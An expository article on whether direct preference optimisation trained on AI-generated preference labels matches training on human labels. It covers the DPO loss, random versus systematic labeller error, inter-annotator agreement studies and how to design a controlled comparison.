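# Direct preference optimisation on human labels and on AI labels: does the performance gap hold?

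## What is being compared when only the preference labels change?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the leading way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). The labeller, the one who decides which response is better, can be a person or a language model. Language models can label pairs much more cheaply than people can, so it matters whether the cheaper labels produce a worse model.

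### Two ways to train on comparisons

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Preference training with DPO starts from this model. Example answers have limits as training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that qualities like tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

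Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between pairs of responses in two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

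Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but a language model provides the preference labels instead of people. Liu and colleagues explain that the probability that an AI system prefers one response over the other stands in for the probability that a human does. Early results suggested that RLAIF could match RLHF on summaries and dialogue. DPO on AI labels is sometimes also called RLAIF, although it involves no reinforcement learning.

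Language models are also used as judges, to compare the outputs of models after training. People and reward models can do this too. GPT-4, for example, could both label a study's training pairs and judge its trained models. Labelling and judging are separate jobs, and the study has to report who did each.

### The DPO loss

RLHF and DPO both usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

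$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. This assumption is stronger than it may look. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the formula fixes A's chance of beating C at about 78%. The preferences of people and language models don't have to follow this rule.

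RLHF searches for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty. The penalty is a number called beta ($\beta$) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. This problem has an exact solution: take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

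$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(d(y) + \log Z(x)\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, $d(y)$ is the log-ratio of the two, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another response to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and looking for the model that makes the observed labels most probable, gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

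$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, d_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its weights, and $d_\theta$ is the log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi$. The chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). A log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin is the whole expression inside the outer brackets. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs. The trained model and the reference model are normally identical at the start, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693.

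Suppose that partway through training, with beta at 0.1, the log-ratios for one pair are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The model is now about seven times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the loss is 0.474.

If another labeller marks the other response as better, the prompt, the two texts and the model stay the same, but the log-ratios swap places in the formula, so the margin becomes −0.5 and the loss 0.974. The next training step then raises the probability of the response it would have lowered. The update is also stronger, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it (0.62 under the new label, 0.38 under the old). The loss does not depend on who the labeller was. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO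 Implicit Rewards*, a 2024 paper on reusing DPO's own scores, accordingly uses the same symbol, a 0 or a 1, for a human's choice and an AI system's choice.

The smaller beta is, the further the model must move from its starting point to fit a label. For the formula to give the chosen response a 90% chance of being the better one, the two log-ratios must differ by 22 when beta is 0.1, but by only 4.4 when beta is 0.5.

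Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, analysed an ideal case in which preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the data contain the true share $\alpha$ of raters who favour the chosen response. In that case, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the chosen response by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With a 60–40 split among raters, that factor is 1.5 at beta 1 and about 58 at beta 0.1, so a modest majority can become a near-certainty in the model's output. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe work in which lowering beta generally helped, until very low values produced extreme probabilities for a few tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) and the output degenerated.

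The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The DPO loss measures every change relative to this model, so two runs with different reference models are different experiments even if their labels are identical.

### A text generator with a scorer inside

"Preference model" can mean the Bradley-Terry formula, a network that scores responses or, loosely, the model that DPO produces. DPO trains a text generator, but the generator can also score any response using $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is called the implicit reward. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, scores responses this way, summing the difference in log-probability over tokens.

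*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as a separately trained reward model. On five datasets that differed from the training data, it was less accurate than the separate model, by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

A DPO run can therefore succeed in two ways. The trained model can predict preference labels well, which an evaluator measures by counting how often the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response in pairs held out of training. It can also write better responses, which a judge assesses by comparing its responses to new prompts with those of another model or with a fixed set of answers. The model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response, and the held-out win rate is the win rate on prompts that did not occur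 in training.

Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate against human-written summaries of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, with GPT-4 as judge. When the two models' summaries were compared directly, human judges preferred DPO's in 58% of cases. With GPT-4 as judge, the figure was 54% when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not. The summaries were the same each time, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged it.

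A model can get better at predicting preference labels while its own responses get worse, because the DPO loss covers only the responses in the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath set this out formally. A training step may improve the ordering of two recorded responses and also shift probability towards poor responses that the dataset does not contain, which lowers both the loss and the win rate.

Even on the recorded pairs, the implicit reward can favour the chosen response while the model remains more likely to write the rejected one. In the earlier worked pair, suppose the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −70, and training changed these to −78 and −73. The implicit reward now orders the pair correctly, but the model is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected response. Chen and colleagues found that this is usual. They trained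 Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human-labelled dialogue. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order.

They then tracked the win rate through training, with GPT-4 as judge. At first it rose along with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. Later the win rate fell while that share kept rising and the test loss kept improving. The 500 prompts came from the training data, so this was not a held-out win rate, and the model was small by current standards. Still, the result is evidence against judging the quality of a model's writing by its accuracy on preference labels.

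A model trained on AI labels may well be worse at predicting held-out human labels, since it learned a different labeller's choices, and yet write responses that people like just as much. The opposite could also happen. The win rate is the better measure of what a user gets. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and the frequency with which the model produces each response. The proof does not settle whose preferences should count, which is most of the difficulty when there are two labellers.

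### The controlled question

Zhang and Ranganath also break preference data into four parts: a source of prompts, a source for the first response, a source for the second response, and a labeller that chooses between the two responses. A fair comparison changes only the labeller. People and a language model label the same pairs, and DPO runs once on each set of labels, starting from the same SFT model and using the same settings. The two resulting models are the human arm and the AI arm. The label gap is the difference in their quality, as measured by a stated judge.

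Both arms must start from the same SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues had no ready-made SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they fine-tuned a base model on the chosen responses. If each arm did this with its own labels, the two arms would differ before DPO began.

Many comparisons of human and AI feedback change more than the preference labels. If one model is trained on human-labelled dialogue and another on UltraFeedback, a large AI-labelled dataset, the prompts and responses differ as well as the labeller. In Constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF from Anthropic, the model being trained writes the response pairs, and an AI system picks the better response in each. In online versions of DPO, a stronger language model may label new responses during training, so the model trained on AI labels sees text that no human labelled. When that model does better, the difference may come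 from the responses it was trained on rather than the labels.

Exchanging human labels for AI labels one for one answers a narrower question than the one a developer faces. It leaves out much of the case for AI labels, which are cheap enough to buy in bulk and can be collected on fresh responses. But without this controlled comparison, nobody can tell whether AI labels are as good as human ones or just more numerous.

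Two human-labelled datasets recur in this research:

- **Anthropic HH-RLHF** (for "helpful and harmless") contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each ends with two responses from a large, unnamed language model and a label for the one that a human preferred.
- **Reddit TL;DR** contains forum posts for a model to summarise. The human preferences that go with it compare pairs of summaries, which came from an SFT model similar to the one Rafailov and colleagues used but not identical to it.

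Both datasets store the prompt and the two responses with each label, so a researcher can replace the human choices with a language model's. The model will agree with the person on some pairs, and those pairs will be identical in both training sets. Any performance gap caused by the labels has to come from the pairs where they disagree.

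## How do human and AI labels differ, and what does DPO learn from the difference?

If a person and a language model agree on 75% of 10,000 preference pairs, only the 2,500 disputed pairs can separate the two arms. The loss function shows how. Reversing the label on a pair with margin $m$ changes its loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, a difference of exactly $m$ (0.5 in the earlier worked pair). For any one model, then, the total losses on the two sets of labels differ by

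$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{disputed}} m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the margin in favour of the response that the person chose.

The agreement rate determines only the number of terms in this sum. The direction in which the AI arm drifts depends on what the disputed pairs have in common. If the AI labeller made random errors, the pairs share little, and the model has no rule to learn from them. But a labeller that favours longer responses, for example, gives the disputed pairs a common feature that the AI arm can learn.

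### Random errors

Suppose that a share $p$ of people would choose response A over response B, and that a labeller passes on one person's choice but flips it with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A then gets the "chosen" label in two ways: the person prefers A and the labeller reports this correctly, or the person prefers B and the labeller flips it. The share of labels in favour of A is

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

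With $p$ at 0.9 and $e$ at 0.2, $q$ is 0.74. A perfectly fitted DPO model would reach a margin equal to the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, which the noise lowers from 2.20 to 1.05. At a beta of 0.1, the two log-ratios need to differ by about 10.5 instead of 22. The noisy labels therefore move the model less than half as far, but still in the right direction. Because $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, the majority stays on the same side as long as the labeller flips fewer than half of the labels.

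Random errors also raise the number of labels a developer needs. When a preference is close to an even split, estimating it with the same precision takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when the error rate $e$ is 0.2. A developer can often afford the extra labels if they come from an AI.

The averaging works only if the data contain many similar pairs. When each pair has a single label, a model that trains for too long can memorise individual mistakes. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy preference data, argues that DPO may make this worse because it gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label, and these can include the mislabelled pairs.

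Some variants of the loss correct for random flips. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell described in 2023, mixes the loss for the recorded label with a small share of the loss for the opposite label. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, subtracts the opposite-label loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

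This works because the wrong-order losses cancel when averaged over the flips. The recorded order is right with probability $1-e$ and reversed with probability $e$, so the average is the right-order loss multiplied by $(1-e)^2 - e^2$, which equals $1-2e$. Dividing by $1-2e$ leaves the loss on clean labels. At $e = 0.5$ the labels are random and contain nothing to learn, so the denominator is zero.

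The correction needs a known flip rate that is the same for every pair. The guide suggests that rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation. Even with random flips, the corrected losses only slowed DPO's decline in *CompassDPO* (2026), which reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset.

### Systematic bias

Suppose that the better response is the longer one in 7,500 of the 10,000 pairs. One labeller chooses the worse response in a random quarter of the pairs, and another always chooses the longer response. Both are right on 75% of pairs.

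| Labeller | Right when the better response is longer (7,500 pairs) | Right when the better response is shorter (2,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, $e = 0.25$ | 75% | 75% |
| Always chooses the longer response | 100% | 0% |

The length-biased labeller reverses every label in the right-hand column, so DPO trains the model towards the worse response on that whole class of pairs. More data does not fix this, because another 10,000 labels would include another 2,500 reversed ones and reinforce the error. A weaker length bias also reverses the direction of training if it makes the labeller choose the longer response in more than half of such pairs. If people choose the shorter response in 70% of them and the labeller chooses it in 30%, the log-odds of choosing the shorter response change from +0.85 to −0.85.

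The damage may also spread beyond that class. The model may start to write longer responses to all prompts, because "longer is better" fits every label this labeller produced and is a simpler rule than quality.

The robust loss would push the model further in the wrong direction. In effect, it solves the flip formula for $p$, giving $p = (q-e)/(1-2e)$. With $e$ set to 0.25, this turns the biased labeller's $q$ of 0 in the right-hand column into −0.5, which is not a possible probability.

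An AI labeller's bias can also produce a firm preference where people are nearly indifferent. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 30 pairs of responses with equivalent content, one in markdown (such as headings and bullet points) and the other in plain prose. Two people chose the markdown version in 57% of their verdicts and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Four out of five language models chose it almost every time. Two people are a small sample, and the models were acting as judges, not labelling data for DPO. But if a labeller had the same bias, DPO would learn a strong preference for markdown from its labels, even though readers barely care about the format.

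### How often labellers agree

Comparing labellers with one another helps to distinguish random error from bias. Two labellers who each err independently on 20% of pairs match the truth 80% of the time, but match each other only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found instead that language models classifying online replies agreed with each other more than with the manual labels. The paper takes this as a sign of shared bias, and choosing the model with the best accuracy score did not reduce that bias. However, the same pattern would appear if the models were always right and the manual labels contained errors.

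Agreement between two people is a useful baseline for agreement between a person and the model. A person and the model will agree more often than two people do if people make independent mistakes on labels that the model gets right, but they may well agree less often if the model has a bias of its own.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found the pattern that suggests bias. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to label 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Two people labelled each pair, following deliberately loose instructions about "quality", and could answer that neither response was better. The two gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "neither" counts as compatible with any answer. Their kappa was 0.40, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

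Language models mostly agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8, but they agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The pairs the models disagreed on most also overlapped by less than 7% with the pairs people disagreed on most.

These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people rose with size. The main method compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two responses, rather than asking it to choose one. When Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the models directly, the best three had correlations with human labels of only 0.2 to 0.25.

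*TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data, reports results more favourable to AI labels. On 300 pairs, with ties allowed, two people agreed on nearly 80%. A person and a language model agreed on around 80%, and on 90.33% in the best case. Two language models agreed on more than 90%.

We can't expect an AI labeller to match a single person on every pair, because people make mistakes. If two people agree on 80% of pairs and err independently at the same rate, each errs on about 11%. A flawless labeller would match either of them on about 89%, so an AI labeller with 80% agreement is about nine points below that maximum.

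How often two people agree on a label varies a great deal with the task, so an agreement rate from one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), labellers decided whether a response broke a specific rule. Two people agreed in 88.9% of cases, and a person and a language model agreed in 86.7%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where labellers chose the more persuasive of two arguments, two people agreed only 56.0% of the time.

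Many disputed pairs may be close calls. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three language-model votes to label pairs of grammar corrections, then had four people check 100 of them. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of cases when the AI vote was unanimous and 57.9% when it was 2–1. Each group had at most 50 pairs, so these figures are rough. But if most of the 2,500 disputed pairs in the opening example were close calls, reversing them would have little effect on the AI arm's performance.

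*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) separates noise from bias more directly. It fits a preference function to each type of evaluator and treats whatever that function cannot explain as irreducible error. It measures the distance between the human function and the model's separately, as preference misalignment. The irreducible error was 0.321 for GPT-4o, 1.139 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.251 for people. Part of the human figure reflects differences in taste between people, whereas GPT-4o is a single evaluator. DPO trains on everyone's labels together, so these differences act much like random error. GPT-4o's consistency does not make its labels better for training, because a labeller can be consistently wrong.

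### What people and GPT-4-Turbo reward

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured which qualities of a response different labellers reward in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They left out ties and longer conversations, and balanced the sample across types of request, including 400 unsafe ones. The users' votes were the human labels. 32 language models labelled the same pairs, seeing each in both orders to cancel any preference for either position.

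GPT-4-Turbo also rated the responses on 29 properties, such as clarity, politeness and whether a response admits its limits. (A word count measured length.) For each pair, a property scored +1, −1 or 0 depending on which response had more of it. Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to each labeller's choices:

$$P(\text{A is chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

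Here $\phi_i$ is the score on property $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the labeller appears to give it. The value $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ is the chance that a response wins when it is better on that property alone, so 50% means the labeller is indifferent to the property.

Human and GPT-4-Turbo labels differed most clearly in how heavily they penalised errors. Averaged over all types of request, a response with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of being preferred by people and a 76.2% chance of being preferred by GPT-4-Turbo. In log-odds, the effect of severe errors was about twice as large for GPT-4-Turbo. For moderate errors the chances were 52.5% and 58.0%, and for minor errors both were close to 50%.

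People marked down responses that admitted their limits, especially in casual conversation and after unsafe requests. They favoured responses that supported their own opinions and paid little attention to whether a response corrected a mistake in the question. GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to clarity and harmlessness, and it rewarded corrections when a request was unsafe or contained a mistake. But for creative writing and everyday tasks, people and GPT-4-Turbo had the same top three properties: novelty, no severe errors and meeting the user's constraints.

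Length was among the top three properties for people in conversation and on knowledge questions, but not for GPT-4-Turbo. Replacing these people with GPT-4-Turbo might therefore make the AI arm less wordy, the opposite of the length bias in the example above. The direction of a bias has to be measured for each labeller and dataset.

GPT-4-Turbo both identified severe errors in the responses and chose between them, so the same factual mistake could affect both judgements and exaggerate how much correctness influenced its choices. Four authors checked the errors it identified and agreed with 85.1% of them. The regression assumes that the properties act independently, and it predicted about 80% of choices for most labellers. GPT-4-Turbo dates from late 2023, and newer models may weigh these properties differently.

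DPO can pass a labeller's preferences on to the model it trains. Li and colleagues used it to train Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on labels from a regression fitted to GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 6.5% to 17.3%. When GPT-4-Turbo was both the source of the preferences and the judge, the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.1%.

### DPO with unreliable labellers

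In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when the labeller makes many systematic mistakes. Their tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca). In most experiments a small model supervised a larger one. For example, Gemma 2B wrote the answers used to fine-tune Mistral 7B, and a classifier built on Gemma 2B then supplied the preference labels for DPO. The first two tasks were scored directly for accuracy, and GPT-4o judged the third.

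Fine-tuning on the flawed answers still produced a model that did better than its small supervisor. DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. With only the 15% of labels about which the classifier was most confident, accuracy on the maths problems was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four. With all the labels, it was 32% after one round.

The unreliable labels were a large part of the problem. With an oracle that always chose the better answer, DPO improved the same SFT model, and small values of beta worked best. With the unreliable labels, a small beta let the model fit the labeller's mistakes and lose accuracy. A large enough beta gave a small gain but kept the model so close to its starting point that DPO could correct few of the errors learned in fine-tuning. The best beta therefore depends on how good the labels are and may differ between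 human and AI labels.

Losses designed for randomly flipped labels did little to improve DPO. After four rounds, accuracy was 35.3% with conservative DPO, 33.9% with robust DPO and 34.1% with plain DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that these losses helped little because the labeller's errors were systematic. This fits the algebra above, but the differences are small, and the flawed example answers may also have contributed. Their own method, which uses the comparisons to replace bad example answers and then retrains the model from scratch, reached 37.9%.

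People under time pressure were better labellers than the small models. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 70B, online workers wrote 1,000 example answers to everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. They also made 1,000 preference comparisons in each of two rounds, with 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. DPO on these labels did improve on the SFT model. It improved quickly and then levelled off with a small beta, and improved slowly with a large one.

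Ye and colleagues note that these results most resembled their simulations with flawed example answers but reliable comparisons. Even hurried people can apparently tell which of two ordinary answers is better. DPO failed outright when the labellers were much weaker than the model being trained. Using GPT-4o to label pairs for a small open model is close to the reverse, so that failure does not show that DPO would fail on such labels.

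### Is the human label the truth?

Counting an AI label as wrong whenever it differs from the human one assumes that the human label is right. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that people often answer a labelling question without having a preference, or construct one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Survey researchers have documented both behaviours for sixty years.

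The evidence comes from people who rated similar or identical material more than once on a scale of 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 19.9% of these repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 35.7% differed by that much. One person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

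Ghafouri and colleagues find that these inconsistencies lean in one direction, so collecting more labels would not average them out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

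They also consider the objections that inattention might cause the inconsistencies, and that a noise model with separate parameters for each labeller might account for them. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that an answer that reflects no preference needs different treatment from one that depends on context. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is across preference datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a trained model.

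The main weakness of this evidence is that it consists of ratings, while DPO uses choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Still, choosing may be no more reliable than rating. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people do both, and the two methods gave the same preference for only 60% of pairs. Different people also agreed with each other about as often when rating as when choosing.

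Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared human and AI labels with written principles. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as not helping with illegal activity. When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, human labels went against the principles in 28.9% of pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels did so in 9.3% and 6.9% of pairs, respectively.

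This is weaker evidence against human labels than it looks, because the people who labelled these datasets did not work from the 21 principles, and two language models may misread a principle in the same way. Claude could also decline to choose, and those pairs were not counted.

On HH-RLHF, a reward model based on Llama-3 8B and trained on the human labels disagreed with the consensus in 21.8% of pairs, less often than the labels themselves did. This would be expected if some of the human disagreements were random errors that training averaged out. The disagreements that remained after training were probably systematic. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the disagreement rate fell by less than one percentage point.

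A human label is better treated as a measurement than as the truth, and how much weight it deserves depends on the question. If a human and an AI labeller disagree about whether a sum is correct, the human can be wrong, and a checked answer should override both labels. If they disagree about tone or length, the standard is what the people who will read the responses prefer, so an AI labeller with different tastes is biased by definition. Some disagreements also involve a policy choice. The Chatbot Arena users disliked responses that stated the model's limits after an unsafe request, and a developer may have good reason not to train on that preference.

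When the human and AI labels for a pair disagree, one human label isn't enough to tell why, but labels from several other people can help. If most of them agree with one label, the other, whether human or AI, is probably a mistake. If they split evenly, it hardly matters which label DPO trained on.

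## How should the two training runs be set up?

The two training runs should differ only in their labels, so that any performance gap can be attributed to the pairs on which the human and AI labels disagree. This is easy to get wrong because labels can also affect which pairs survive filtering, what the SFT model learns and which value of beta looks best.

### Prompts and response pairs

The experimenter first fixes the prompts and the two responses to each. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model writes both responses, so DPO trains on text that the model might produce. The AI labeller should not write either response, since it may favour its own style.

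The rule for choosing pairs must not depend on either labeller. For example, if an experimenter kept only pairs the AI labeller was confident about, the model trained on human labels would learn from a dataset chosen to suit the AI labeller. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as part of the experimental design, because it affects the trained model's quality under a fixed labelling budget.

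The experimenter should also set aside validation and test prompts before anyone labels anything, and split the data by prompt, not by pair. MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 10,461 pairs but only 5,323 different prompts. If each prompt had exactly two pairs and a random fifth of all pairs went into the test set, about 80% of the test pairs would share their prompt with a training pair, so the win rate on those prompts would not be held out. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, avoided a similar problem by splitting records by patient when they trained a model to summarise hospital stays.

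### Instructions for people and for the model

The human and AI labellers need the same written criteria. If people choose the response they like better while the model is prompted to choose the more accurate one, the arms differ in their instructions as well as their labellers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a small check of an AI judge in which ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of outputs on the judge's own four criteria (accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity). The volunteers did not know which system had written which output, and the left–right order was random. The same setup works for labelling training data.

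The team needs to test the AI labeller's prompt on pairs outside the experiment. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, asked five open models to choose between responses. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, matched the original labels on 89.9% of pairs from Nectar, another preference dataset, but on only 47.2% of pairs from HH-RLHF, slightly worse than chance. A few hundred test pairs would reveal agreement this low before the team paid for any training.

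The prompt should stay fixed after the pilot, because rewriting it until the AI labels matched the human ones would make the AI labels depend on the human labels.

### Ties and inconsistent verdicts

The AI labeller should see each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. If it chooses the same response both times, that is its label. If its choice changes with the order, the pair has no usable label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the order and pooled repeated votes from several models. Randomising the order turns a preference for one position into random error, whereas showing both orders also reveals which pairs that preference affected. Human labellers would remember a pair they had just seen, so it is more practical to show them each pair once, in random order.

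The experimenter has to decide before labelling starts how to handle ties and inconsistent verdicts. These can be common, and ties alone made up about 26% of the MultiPref annotations in *ResponseRank*. Developers often discard such pairs, but discarding them only from the AI arm would leave it with fewer and clearer pairs, and that difference could produce a performance gap by itself.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train translation and summarisation models on clear pairs alone, and then on clear pairs plus near-ties. Adding the near-ties lowered output quality at almost every distance from the reference model, and it kept the trained models closer to that reference. The second effect follows from the algebra, because when opinion on a pair is evenly split, perfect training leaves the reference model's odds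 between the two outputs unchanged. A model trained on AI labels without ties might therefore beat one trained on human labels with ties, even if the two labellers agreed on every clear pair.

One fair rule is to drop a pair from both arms if either labeller gives no verdict. But if people tie on 26% of pairs, the AI labeller is inconsistent on 15%, and the two are independent, the rule drops 37% of pairs. Many of these will be close calls on which the labellers would have disagreed, so the rule also shrinks the difference under study.

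The other fair rule is to make both labellers choose a response in every pair. People pick one even when they see no difference, and a coin flip decides when the AI labeller's answers are inconsistent. This is the better default because it keeps every pair in both training runs. A second analysis can drop the unclear pairs from both.

A loss function can also take ties as a third kind of label. In one version that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested, the chance that one response beats another is $\sigma(d - \log 3)$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores. Two responses with equal scores then each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. Adding ties did not reduce performance with losses of this kind. But with such a loss, the experiment would no longer test ordinary DPO.

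### One person or several?

In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, two people comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's agreed only 65% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and people erred independently, each person would be wrong about 23% of the time, and a majority vote of three people would be wrong about 13% of the time.

Voting does not remove errors that people share. It also overstates agreement. If 90% of people prefer a response, a majority of three will choose it 97% of the time, so at the same beta, DPO would push the model further from the reference model on majority labels than on single labels.

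Careless labelling can affect the trained model as much as the difference between human and AI labels that the runs are meant to measure. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) simulated users who sometimes followed a reward model's scores and sometimes chose at random. Removing the fifth of users who seemed least attentive left less data but raised the DPO model's win rate over its starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. Because the users were simulated, these figures only suggest how large the effect would be with real people.

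An experiment that compares hurried labels from single crd workers with labels from a carefully prompted language model tests labelling effort as much as it tests who did the labelling. The model may have been given a detailed prompt, shown each pair twice and allowed several votes, while the person had 30 seconds. If training on the AI labels gives the better result, more careful human labelling might have reversed it. Collecting three human labels per pair lets the experimenter do one training run on a single label and another on the majority label, and report both. Three votes from one language model are not equivalent to labels from three people, because they average out the model's randomness but repeat its biases.

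If the experimenter excludes careless workers, other people should relabel the pairs those workers labelled. If those pairs were deleted from the human-label run alone, the two runs would differ in their data as well as their labels.

### One SFT model for both arms

Both arms start from the same SFT model, which also serves as their reference. Fine-tuning each arm on its own labeller's chosen responses first would give the two arms different starting models. This is an easy mistake to make, because Rafailov and colleagues prepared their dialogue model this way, though with only one set of labels.

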